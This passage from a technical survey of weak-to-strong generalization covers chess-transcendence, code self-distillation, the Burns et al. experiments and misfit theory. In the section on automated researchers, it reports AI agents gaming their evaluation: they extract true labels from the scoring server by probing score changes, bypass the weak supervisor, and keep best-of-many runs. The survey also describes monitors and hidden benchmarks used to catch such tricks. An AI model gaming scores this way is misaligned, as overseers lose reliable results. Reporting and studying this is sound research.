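A student may also improve on its teacher because it matches the teacher imperfectly. Stanton and colleagues found imperfect matching even on the training images. When they trained a 20-layer network to imitate another of the same design, the two agreed on only 79% of those images after 300 passes and 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement, but training from a random start did not find that solution. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when they set the student's starting weights three-eighths of the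 way from random values to the teacher's, but a quarter of the way was not enough. In related experiments with averaged teachers, a teacher's own students often agreed with it only slightly more than another teacher's students did. Much of the agreement between student and teacher may therefore come from both being right.

Imperfect matching lets other influences shape the student, such as a preference for smooth solutions or a feature that the teacher missed, but it does not by itself make the student better. Noisy Student is designed to increase these influences. Stanton and colleagues found that a combination of heavy distortions cut agreement between student and teacher on the training images to about 60%.

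### Chess players who make different mistakes

A student with many teachers can also gain because the teachers' mistakes may cancel out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess games from the website Lichess. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game, using only games between players rated below a set limit. The training data included no boards, rules or labels marking moves as good or bad. The researchers then rated each network from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

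The networks trained only on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at low temperature. At temperature T, a model chooses each possible output with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability it learned. At T = 1 it follows the learned probabilities, and as T approaches zero it almost always chooses the most probable output.

Take three players and four positions, each with one good move. The network learns from all three players equally.

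| Position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Network at T = 1 | Network near T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | 67% right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right | 67% right | right |
| C | right | right | wrong | 67% right | right |
| D | same wrong move | same wrong move | right | 33% right | wrong |

In positions A to C, every player is right two times out of three. So is the network at T = 1, because its probabilities are the average of the players' choices. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that in such a setting a network sampled at T = 1 can never beat the best player. At T = 0.5, the probability of the good move rises to (2/3)² / [(2/3)² + (1/3)²] = 80%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

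This fails in position D, where two players make the same error. The wrong move is then the most common one, so lowering the temperature removes the one-in-three chance of playing the right move. Methods that use a majority vote as a training reward have the same weakness.

However, the right move needs only a plurality, not a majority. Suppose there are ten players, each of whom knows the right move in a different tenth of all positions and otherwise picks at random from 20 moves. In any position, the right move has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 14.5%, and each wrong one 4.5%. The network near T = 0 therefore always plays the right move, even though each player finds it only 14.5% of the time. The same happens with a single player who blunders at random.

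In the real games, the benefit was concentrated in a few positions. For the network trained only on players rated below 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if most moves are easy and games are decided by occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

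A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since stronger players' moves varied less in the positions common enough to measure. But the other two networks also reached only about 1500, which may be the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position. The researchers describe the effect as the removal of errors and say it gives no evidence of solutions a human expert could not devise.

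### A model that learns from its own unchecked code

With a language model as its own teacher, there is no crowd of players to average over. If a model trains on its own answers, sampled at T = 1, it should on average learn nothing. Each answer pushes the model to make that answer more likely, but weighted by the probabilities the model already has, these pushes cancel exactly:

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

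Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, avoided this by changing how the model samples. They had the model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, usually at a temperature above 1 and with the least likely tokens excluded. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions without running any of them. They filtered out only empty answers and single-line stubs.

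Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, raised its single-attempt success rate from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. On hard problems, the rate rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. The other five models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. The researchers searched for good temperatures on the same benchmark, which may have inflated the main result, but Qwen3-30B-Instruct still gained 8.5 points on an older set of 374 problems.

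Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the value after `if n ==`, but many wrong tokens each have a small probability. At a "fork", several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive call. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but makes the model try the same approach every time. Raising it lets the model try different approaches at forks, but also causes more errors at locks.

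Training on the altered samples treats the two differently. Write K for the total probability that the student gives to the tokens that survived the exclusion. The loss at each position is then

−log K + (the mismatch with the teacher's altered probabilities among the surviving tokens)

The first term moves probability away from the excluded tokens. At a lock, hardly any tokens remain, so the right one gains probability. At a fork, several remain, and the high sampling temperature makes their probabilities more equal. In a small simulation with known probabilities, fine-tuning raised the probability of the right token at a lock from 75% to 94.8%, and the best overall success rate at any temperature from 8.3% to 13.8%.

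The model was not mainly learning from correct programs. One run sampled at a temperature of 2, excluded nothing, and produced near-gibberish. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable block of code, yet the fine-tuned model scored 48.1%. The method lowered some other scores, especially for smaller models. A 4-billion-parameter model fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripting, although the 30-billion-parameter models changed little outside competitive programming.

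Decoding settings also reshape probabilities, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested whether changing the temperature could produce the gain without training. Across a range of temperatures, the original 30-billion-parameter model scored between 41.3% and 43.5%. They also prove that the usual settings, in any order, can only cut off the bottom of the model's ranking and raise the remaining probabilities to a single power, so they cannot sharpen locks and flatten forks at the same time.

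The proof covers only decoders that apply each setting once. A student that fitted its training samples perfectly would have the original model's probabilities after the training-time temperature and exclusions. A decoder could match that student without fine-tuning by computing those probabilities directly and then applying the evaluation settings.

The real student probably didn't reproduce its target perfectly. In the gibberish run, with nothing excluded, a perfect student at temperature T would behave just like the original model at 2T. The student did best at temperatures between about 0.8 and 1.1, which correspond to 1.6 to 2.2 for the original. Yet it scored 48.1%, while the original never scored above 43.5%. Unless the researchers tested the original only at temperatures below 1.6, some of the gain came from the student failing to reproduce its target.

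## A GPT-2-level supervisor and a GPT-4 student

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI gave the student a much larger initial advantage over its teacher than it had in most of the cases so far. They fine-tuned large pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from small ones. The largest model had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. They meant the experiment as a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The smaller supervisors were about as capable as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, though GPT-2 itself was not among them.

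This experiment gave weak-to-strong generalization its name, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated from its three training runs. The supervisor labelled a part of the data it had not trained on, so its labels contained the mistakes it makes on new examples.

### Three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used three families of tasks:

- **Language benchmarks.** They turned 22 public datasets on ethics, common sense, logical inference, sentiment and similar subjects into yes-or-no questions, with about half the answers "yes". The supervisor's label was a probability.
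- **Chess puzzles.** The model read the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and had to give the best next move. The supervisor's label was the move it considered most likely.
- **Reward modelling.** The model saw a conversation with two possible replies and had to predict which one a human labeller had preferred. The data came from the training of ChatGPT's own reward models.

Reward modelling matters most for oversight, because reward models score other models' answers during training. It was also the task where weak supervision worked worst.

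| Task | PGR after plain fine-tuning | With a larger student, PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close in size | falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | changes little |

Students outperformed their supervisors in virtually every setting. On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. But beating the supervisor did not always mean that the supervision had helped. In chess, some large students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models had before fine-tuning.

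Burns and colleagues improved reward modelling by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, including the replies people ranked worst, without showing it any preferences. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the comparison model trained on true labels the same extra training. PGR reached 30–40% only when they also used true labels to decide when to stop training, which a real supervisor could not do. They did not explain why reward modelling was so much harder than the language benchmarks.

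### A loss that lets the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards the supervisor's label even when the label is wrong. To counter this on the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss. Write f(x) for the student's probability of "yes" on question x, f_w(x) for the weak supervisor's, and CE for cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The auxiliary confidence loss is

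L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f̂(x) is the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 or 0. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the two terms combine into one:

L = CE(f(x), (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x))

The student therefore trains on a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own answer. Das and Sanghavi's refitted student also trained on a mixture, but it combined a noisy version of the true label with a teacher's prediction.

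Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down to 0.3. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its answer. For smaller students α was 0.5, which gives a target of 0.65. With α = 0.5, even a supervisor that is certain of "no" can only lower the target to 0.5, which makes the student less sure but can't reverse its answer.

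If α were that high from the start, the student might never learn which task the labels were for. Burns and colleagues therefore raised α steadily from zero over the first fifth of training. In the example, the target favours the supervisor's answer until α reaches 0.29, which for the largest students happens about 8% of the way through training. After that, the target favours the student's answer, provided the student still leans towards "yes".

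A student could also satisfy the second term by answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that exactly half the answers in each batch counted as "yes". This builds in a fact the researchers knew about the data. The adjustment made little difference for most models and datasets but helped considerably in a few. It is practical only when there are few possible answers.

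The loss reinforces the student's confident answers whether or not they are right, so it should help most when the student is much more reliable than the supervisor. The results fit this expectation. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of them, but the average gain was not statistically significant. This is weak support for the loss, but it is consistent with the results of Burns and colleagues, who also found little effect with models of about these sizes.

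### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should teach the student to imitate its supervisor exactly, so the student can improve on the supervisor only if it imitates imperfectly. In reward modelling, when the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy against the true labels often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. Since no examples had been repeated by then, the student was learning the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing examples through repetition.

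To measure how much overfitting reduced the student's performance, Burns and colleagues used true labels to find the best point to stop training. On the language benchmarks, stopping there raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. In reward modelling the gain was about 5 points. The confidence loss reduced overfitting, so when the gap between the models was large, stopping at the best point gained only about 5 points on language tasks, rather than 15.

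Another sign of copying was that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 80%. Both can be right on at most 70% of the questions, so both must be wrong on at least 10%. Since the supervisor is wrong on 30%, the student has copied at least a third of its mistakes.

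Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues compared this with the earlier distillation experiments, in which students failed to match teachers of the same design. The confidence loss reduced copying further, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels, even though it was trained on those labels.

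Preliminary experiments with artificial supervisors suggested that students generalize better when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, although the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

### Two differences from supervising superhuman models

Burns and colleagues warned that their experiment might make the future problem look easier than it is. One reason, which they called imitation saliency, is that GPT-4's pretraining hadn't taught it to predict the mistakes of small language models, whereas a model that has learned from human writing can become very good at predicting what people will say. If people then fine-tune a superhuman model on their own judgments, it may reproduce those judgments, including the mistakes.

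The other reason is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the benchmarks, along with good human answers. It also contained chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. The weak labels may therefore have brought out abilities that people had already demonstrated in that text. Human text would contain no such examples of superhuman abilities, so they might be harder to bring out.

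As a partial test, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a stronger vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. Weak supervision can therefore bring out an ability even when the correct answers never appeared in pretraining, at least for recognizing objects in photographs.

### What did the supervisor contribute?

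One could object that the supervisor taught the student nothing if the student could already do the task. Burns and colleagues accept that it could, and rely on this, writing that the supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". But then the student may have surpassed its supervisor before the supervision began, and PGR counts the whole difference between their scores as an effect of the supervision.

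We can calculate the size of that credit from the accuracies that Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) measured on five multiple-choice benchmarks in *Trust Functions*. Their supervisor had 0.6 billion parameters, and their largest student had 14 billion.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Equivalent PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 0 |
| Student, Qwen3-14B, no fine-tuning | 79.4% | 0.78 |
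| Student, random selection of weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 |
| Student, filtered weak labels | 87.1% | 1.00 |
| Student, true labels | 87.0% | 1 |

The student would have had a PGR of 0.78 without any supervision. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress from the untrained student's score. The untrained student scored 7.6 points below one trained on true labels, and training on weak labels closed 87% of that gap. The fine-tuning was therefore useful, but it accounted for much less of the student's lead over its supervisor than PGR implies.

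Their filtering method uses a small network to estimate, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each weak label is correct, and trains the student only on the labels with the highest estimates. The network learns from questions with known answers in a different benchmark, so the method still needs true labels, but not for the target benchmarks. In five of eight combinations of supervisor and student, the result was statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels, and in one it was better.

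Some methods use no supervisor. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists several that have matched fine-tuning on true labels using only a pretrained model and unlabelled questions. In an algorithm from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the model labels all the questions itself and removes contradictions between its answers. It then repeatedly trains on all but one portion of the data and relabels that portion, so that each label comes to fit what the model predicts from the others.

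Eliciting what a model knows can still take work. Burns and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on GPT-4-family models' internal activations to measure how accessible their knowledge was. With true labels, this classifier averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even where its final output was wrong.

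A weak supervisor can also add knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) separates this from elicitation by looking at questions that the supervisor gets right but the strong model gets wrong even after training on true labels. If the weakly supervised student also gets them right, it has probably learned something from the supervisor. Some knowledge did transfer this way in the experiments, but overall the student still generalized more like the strong model trained on true labels than like its supervisor. So the objection is mostly right about where the ability came from. A very weak supervisor can be enough to show a student which task to perform, but the student's pretraining determines how well it can perform it.

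### Nine agents search for a better method

If the student already has the relevant knowledge, a good training method should use that knowledge as well as the weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues left the search for such methods to AI agents. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The task was again to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

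Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total. Each proposed ideas, trained models, and shared findings and code with the others. The agents had no access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000.

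Each agent received a different but vague direction to explore, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the data. These directions helped considerably. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without them quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. All five start from the supervisor's labels, but most combine them with evidence from the student.

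| Method | PGR | Evidence from the student |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe | 0.93 | Its internal activations, and whether its answers stay consistent when the replies swap places |
| Posterior label model | 0.78 | Its preferences before fine-tuning, how stable they are, and its later predictions |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Whether examples that it represents similarly have the same weak label |
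| Confident labels first | 0.68 | None |
| Learnability smoothing | 0.62 | How much its loss on each example falls during training |

The method that uses no evidence from the student trains the student on the supervisor's most confident labels and then, more gently, on all of them. This differs only slightly from a method the human researchers had tuned, which trained on confident labels alone and scored no higher than 0.23. An increase to 0.68 seems large for such a small change, and some of it may come from the agents being free to keep whichever runs scored best.

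### The posterior label model, step by step

The posterior label model treats the correct answer as unknown and estimates it from two imperfect witnesses, the supervisor and the student.

1. Before any fine-tuning, it asks the student which reply is better, A or B. It might use three different prompts with the replies in both orders, giving six results. Each result is a margin, log p(A) − log p(B), which is positive if the student prefers A.
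2. For each pair of replies, it records the supervisor's confidence, the student's average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the two models agree.
3. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to answer "A" when A is better, and when B is better. Both probabilities depend on the features from step 2, so the supervisor can be reliable on some pairs and unreliable on others. There are no true labels to learn from, so it chooses the estimates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
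4. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's preference with the supervisor's label, giving a new probability that A is better. It also adjusts how sharp these probabilities are.
5. It fine-tunes the student on the new probabilities, then repeats steps 3 and 4 with the trained student's predictions as additional evidence. It goes through this cycle twice.

Suppose the student's margins give A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the estimated reliability of the supervisor on such pairs is only 60%, the new probability for A is

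(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

The training target still favours A, despite the supervisor's label. If the supervisor is 90% reliable on such pairs, the same calculation gives A only 31%, so the target agrees with the supervisor's label. If the supervisor is only 50% reliable, A's probability stays at 80%. Once α has reached its maximum, the confidence loss gives the supervisor the same weight on every question, whereas this method sets a separate weight for each pair.

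The supervisor provides only its label and its confidence. The prior preference, its stability across prompts and the later predictions all come from the student. The consistency probe, which scored 0.93, relies even more on the student. It searches the student's activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, and the supervisor's labels are used to determine which end corresponds to better replies. The supervisor also influences which examples the student trains on and provides the labels for a first round of fine-tuning. A later stage adjusts the student without labels, rewarding confident answers that stay consistent when the replies swap places.

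### How much does a PGR of 0.97 prove?

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks, adjusting only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. Anthropic notes that the code result was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on predictions the student made before fine-tuning, which were much less accurate on code.

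They also tried the posterior label model on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful answers. The gain was only 0.5 points, within the range of random variation, apparently because the base model's preferences between replies were too weak. If the student gives A a probability near 50%, Bayes' rule returns the supervisor's label with the supervisor's estimated reliability, and the student's prediction does little to correct it. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model, such as letting it reason before answering, would have produced stronger preferences.

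The technical account identifies the method that failed in production as the posterior label model, which had scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Some reports made the failure sound broader than it was. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed, and Anthropic's summary also calls the tested method the agents' most effective.

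The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor after noticing that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. This is a legitimate outside check, but it bypasses both models and so doesn't test weak supervision. Agents also extracted true labels from the scoring server by changing a single answer and seeing whether the PGR rose or fell. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and after they patched some, the agents found others. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

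Unlimited submissions are a problem even without deliberate cheating. Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the version with the best score and used it to train the next. If a method has a true PGR of 0.5 and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 100 independent runs would score about 0.75 on average, with no improvement in the method. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, the data that researchers use to choose between methods. Limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

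Each score also gave the agents information about the true labels, which helped them select the method. The 0.97 result therefore did not come from the supervisor's labels alone. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times, but kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of that process until the end. The mathematics and code results provide a similar but partial safeguard for the agents' work, because the researchers could still adjust the settings for each task.

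Better-designed tests may reduce the gaming. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems direct experiments, used an automated auditor to check final submissions for scores obtained by forbidden means. The auditor flagged no submissions from several current frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *TasteVal* attributes this partly to careful prompts and tasks.

Some of the April team tightened their design in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples. A monitor read their code before each run, and one benchmark for each behaviour stayed hidden from them. The agents' leading methods improved on the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks,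 and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues caution that the headline score on the visible benchmarks is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is biased upwards.

Those agents optimized safety benchmarks directly, with no weak supervisor, so the August study is better evidence for automated research than for the April result. No outside group appears to have published a replication of the 0.97 by early December 2026.

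## When a student cannot reproduce its supervisor's errors

GPT-4 students beat their much weaker supervisors partly because they failed to copy some of the supervisors' mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) shows that such a failure guarantees a minimum improvement in one simple setting, where the student fits its supervisor's labels as closely as it can. If the student could have learned the true function, its error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the disagreement that remains between the two after training.

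### The misfit inequality

The student is a pretrained network in which training changes only the last layer. The earlier layers turn each input into a list of numbers, called features, and training sets the weight that the last layer gives each feature. Let V be the set of functions the student can compute by varying these weights. V is convex, meaning any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V.

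Write D(f, h) for the average of (f(x) − h(x))² over all inputs x. Let g be the truth, w the supervisor, and s the student, which is the function in V closest to w. If g is in V, then

D(s, g) ≤ D(w, g) − D(s, w)

The left side is the student's error, and the right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

To prove this, move s a small fraction t of the way towards g. Both functions are in V and V is convex, so the new function s + t(g − s) is in V too, and it cannot be closer to w than s is. With E for the average over inputs,

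D(s, w) ≤ E[(w − s − t(g − s))²] = D(s, w) − 2t E[(w − s)(g − s)] + t² D(s, g)

Cancelling D(s, w) and dividing by t leaves 2E[(w − s)(g − s)] ≤ t D(s, g). This holds however small t is, so the average on the left cannot be positive. Now expand the supervisor's error around s:

D(w, g) = D(s, w) + D(s, g) − 2E[(w − s)(g − s)]

The last term, including its minus sign, is at least zero, so D(w, g) is at least D(s, w) + D(s, g). This is the inequality rearranged.

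This can be drawn in the plane, with each function as a point and D as the squared distance between points. Suppose the truth is at (1, 0), the supervisor is at (1.3, 0.8), and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. The supervisor's error is 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.73. The student's closest point to the supervisor is (1.3, 0), where the misfit is 0.8² = 0.64 and the student's error is 0.3² = 0.09. The three points form a right-angled triangle, so the inequality becomes Pythagoras' theorem.

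The student can reproduce only the horizontal part of the supervisor's error, so it inherits all of that part and none of the vertical part. If the supervisor were at (1.9, 0), its error would be entirely horizontal. The student would then match the supervisor exactly, the misfit would be zero, and the ceiling argument would apply in full.

The proof does not depend on how the supervisor's errors arose, so even a systematic error can disappear if the student cannot reproduce it.

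### When the assumptions fail

The same drawing shows what each assumption contributes. The supervisor stays at (1.3, 0.8) throughout.

| Case | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| The truth is at (1, 0.5), off the student's axis | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| The student can reach only (1, 0) and (2, 0.8) | 0.73 | 0.49 | 1.64 |
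| The student ends at (3, 0), not at the closest point | 0.73 | 3.53 | 4.00 |

In the second case, the student discards something true along with the supervisor's error. Charikar and colleagues show that the inequality still holds with an extra term of order √ε, where ε is the squared distance from the truth to the nearest function in V. When they swapped the roles of their two networks, so that the one with better features was the supervisor, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost.

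The swap also shows that "stronger" here means having features that suit the task, which a larger network doesn't always have. When the researchers cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one, and their roles reversed without any swap.

In the third case, the student's options do not form a convex set. It has only two, with nothing in between, and it picks the wrong one because that one is closer to the supervisor. Ordinary classifiers do not form a convex set either, even when only the last layer is trainable, because they use a nonlinear function to turn that layer's output into probabilities. The average of two such classifiers is usually not another classifier of the same form.

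The last case shows that disagreement has no value in itself. A student that ignored its supervisor would have a large misfit and might have learned nothing. The inequality applies only to the misfit that remains after the student has been fitted to the supervisor as closely as possible on all inputs. When the student is fitted to n labelled examples instead, Charikar and colleagues add a term inversely proportional to the fourth root of n, so halving that term takes sixteen times as many examples.

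### Classifiers and other losses

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a convex function ψ and measures how far ψ at one point lies above its tangent drawn at another:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

When ψ(x) = x², this is the squared difference. Another choice of ψ gives the KL divergence, and so covers cross-entropy. A version of Pythagoras' theorem holds for the whole family.

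For classifiers, the guaranteed gain is the reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ supervisor), and the student must be trained to minimize it, whereas standard fine-tuning minimizes the forward divergence. To work around the lack of convexity, Mulgund and Pabbaraju give the student k last layers and average their probabilities. The guarantee then holds up to a shortfall of order 1/√k. The guarantee covers the loss, and a lower loss usually but not always means more correct answers.

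Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor a truth within the student's reach. They pay for this with a guarantee that holds only on average over the randomness in training both models, and with a leftover term. For squared loss,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2 · √(student's error) · √(E[(s − w̄)²])

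Here w̄ is the average of all the supervisors that could have led to this student. A supervisor trained on a different random sample would make somewhat different mistakes. If the student matches w̄, the leftover term is zero and the student improves on its supervisor by the full misfit.

Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide student approaches this average in one regression problem, but the problem is an extreme case. As the number of input dimensions grows, the average supervisor's predictions shrink to zero, so nearly all of any one supervisor's output is random variation. In their experiments with language models, students of several combined supervisors, each trained on a separate part of the data, had lower test loss than students of single supervisors. This fits the theory, but a combination of supervisors is usually also more accurate than each of them, so the students may have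 done better because their labels were better.

The analysis did suggest a useful change to training. Under cross-entropy, a nearly undecided supervisor gives the student almost no signal, while the reverse loss still pushes the student towards the answer the supervisor rates as more likely. Xu and colleagues used the reverse loss for the supervisor's least confident labels and cross-entropy for the rest. On two datasets of human or AI preferences between replies, with every layer trainable, this beat cross-entropy alone in all 12 pairings of supervisor and student, by 0.03 to 3.2 percentage points.

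### How closely misfit tracks the gain

On artificial data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. In experiments on real molecular data, they had eight small transformers of different sizes each supervise a larger one. They then chose the student with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and its misfit. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this method picked the best student, which had an error of 1.07, while the others ranged from 1.12 to 1.24.

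The inequality did not hold exactly there. In all eight cases, the student's error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17. So the misfit was a good guide to which student to pick, but it was larger than the student's actual improvement over its supervisor.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju saw the same with language models. They used the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise three larger ones, training only the last layers, on four datasets of questions and reviews. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss, but the misfit was consistently greater than the gain. One reason is that the larger models still made errors when trained on the true labels. When they measured both against the predictions of the best model trained that way, instead of the true labels, gain and misfit were much closer.

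The theory matches full fine-tuning less closely. A large network with every layer trainable can often fit whatever labels it is given, so its misfit depends as much on when training stops as on what the network can express, as the overfitting in Burns and colleagues' experiments suggests. In the drawing, such a student can leave the axis and reach the supervisor, but it has not yet done so when training stops.

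### Correcting labels through similar examples

The misfit inequality gives the size of a gain but doesn't identify which wrong labels a student will correct. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) addresses this question by considering similar examples, such as paraphrases of the same text.

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 negative film reviews, which form 20 groups of five paraphrases, and mislabels one review in each group as positive. If the student gives all five paraphrases in a group the same answer, it can copy a wrong label only by contradicting four right ones. It therefore fits the labels best by calling every review negative, which contradicts the 20 wrong labels and is correct for all 100 reviews. But if the 20 wrong labels fill four whole groups, the student can fit every label, and doing so copies every error.

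Lang and colleagues call the helpful property expansion. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples that the student might get right, and let it make up a fraction u of all the correctly labelled ones. Its neighbours must then make up more than c · u of the wrongly labelled examples. The larger c is, the more tightly the wrong labels are tied to right ones. For a given true class, and under some further conditions, the student's true error is at most

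d + α(1 − 1.5c) + r · 2α/(1 − 2α)

where d is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels, α is the supervisor's error rate, and r is the share of examples on which the student is not consistent with all the neighbours. In the first arrangement of reviews, c can be just under 1, d and α are both 0.2, and r is zero. The bound is then about 10%, half the supervisor's error rate, although the student in fact makes no errors.

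One experiment tested this on film reviews with a crude supervisor. The supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's features.

| True class | Expansion c | Supervisor's error | Bound on student | Student's error, worst of five runs |
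|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

As the bounds had suggested, the student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. On reviews the supervisor left unlabeled, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, which is far better than guessing.

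A different student could have learned nothing beyond the rule from the same labels. A model that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce the rule perfectly, and have no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word.

One experiment with a single rule is weak evidence for the theory. Measuring c also required true labels to separate the supervisor's right answers from its wrong ones, so expansion is more useful for explaining a correction than for predicting one.

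### Does the student have to be stronger?

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed the student's advantages one by one. Their teacher and student are both linear regressions on the same features, with neither a penalty on rough solutions nor early stopping. The teacher learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the teacher's labels on m new inputs. The student can still outperform the teacher, provided m is smaller than the number of features, p.

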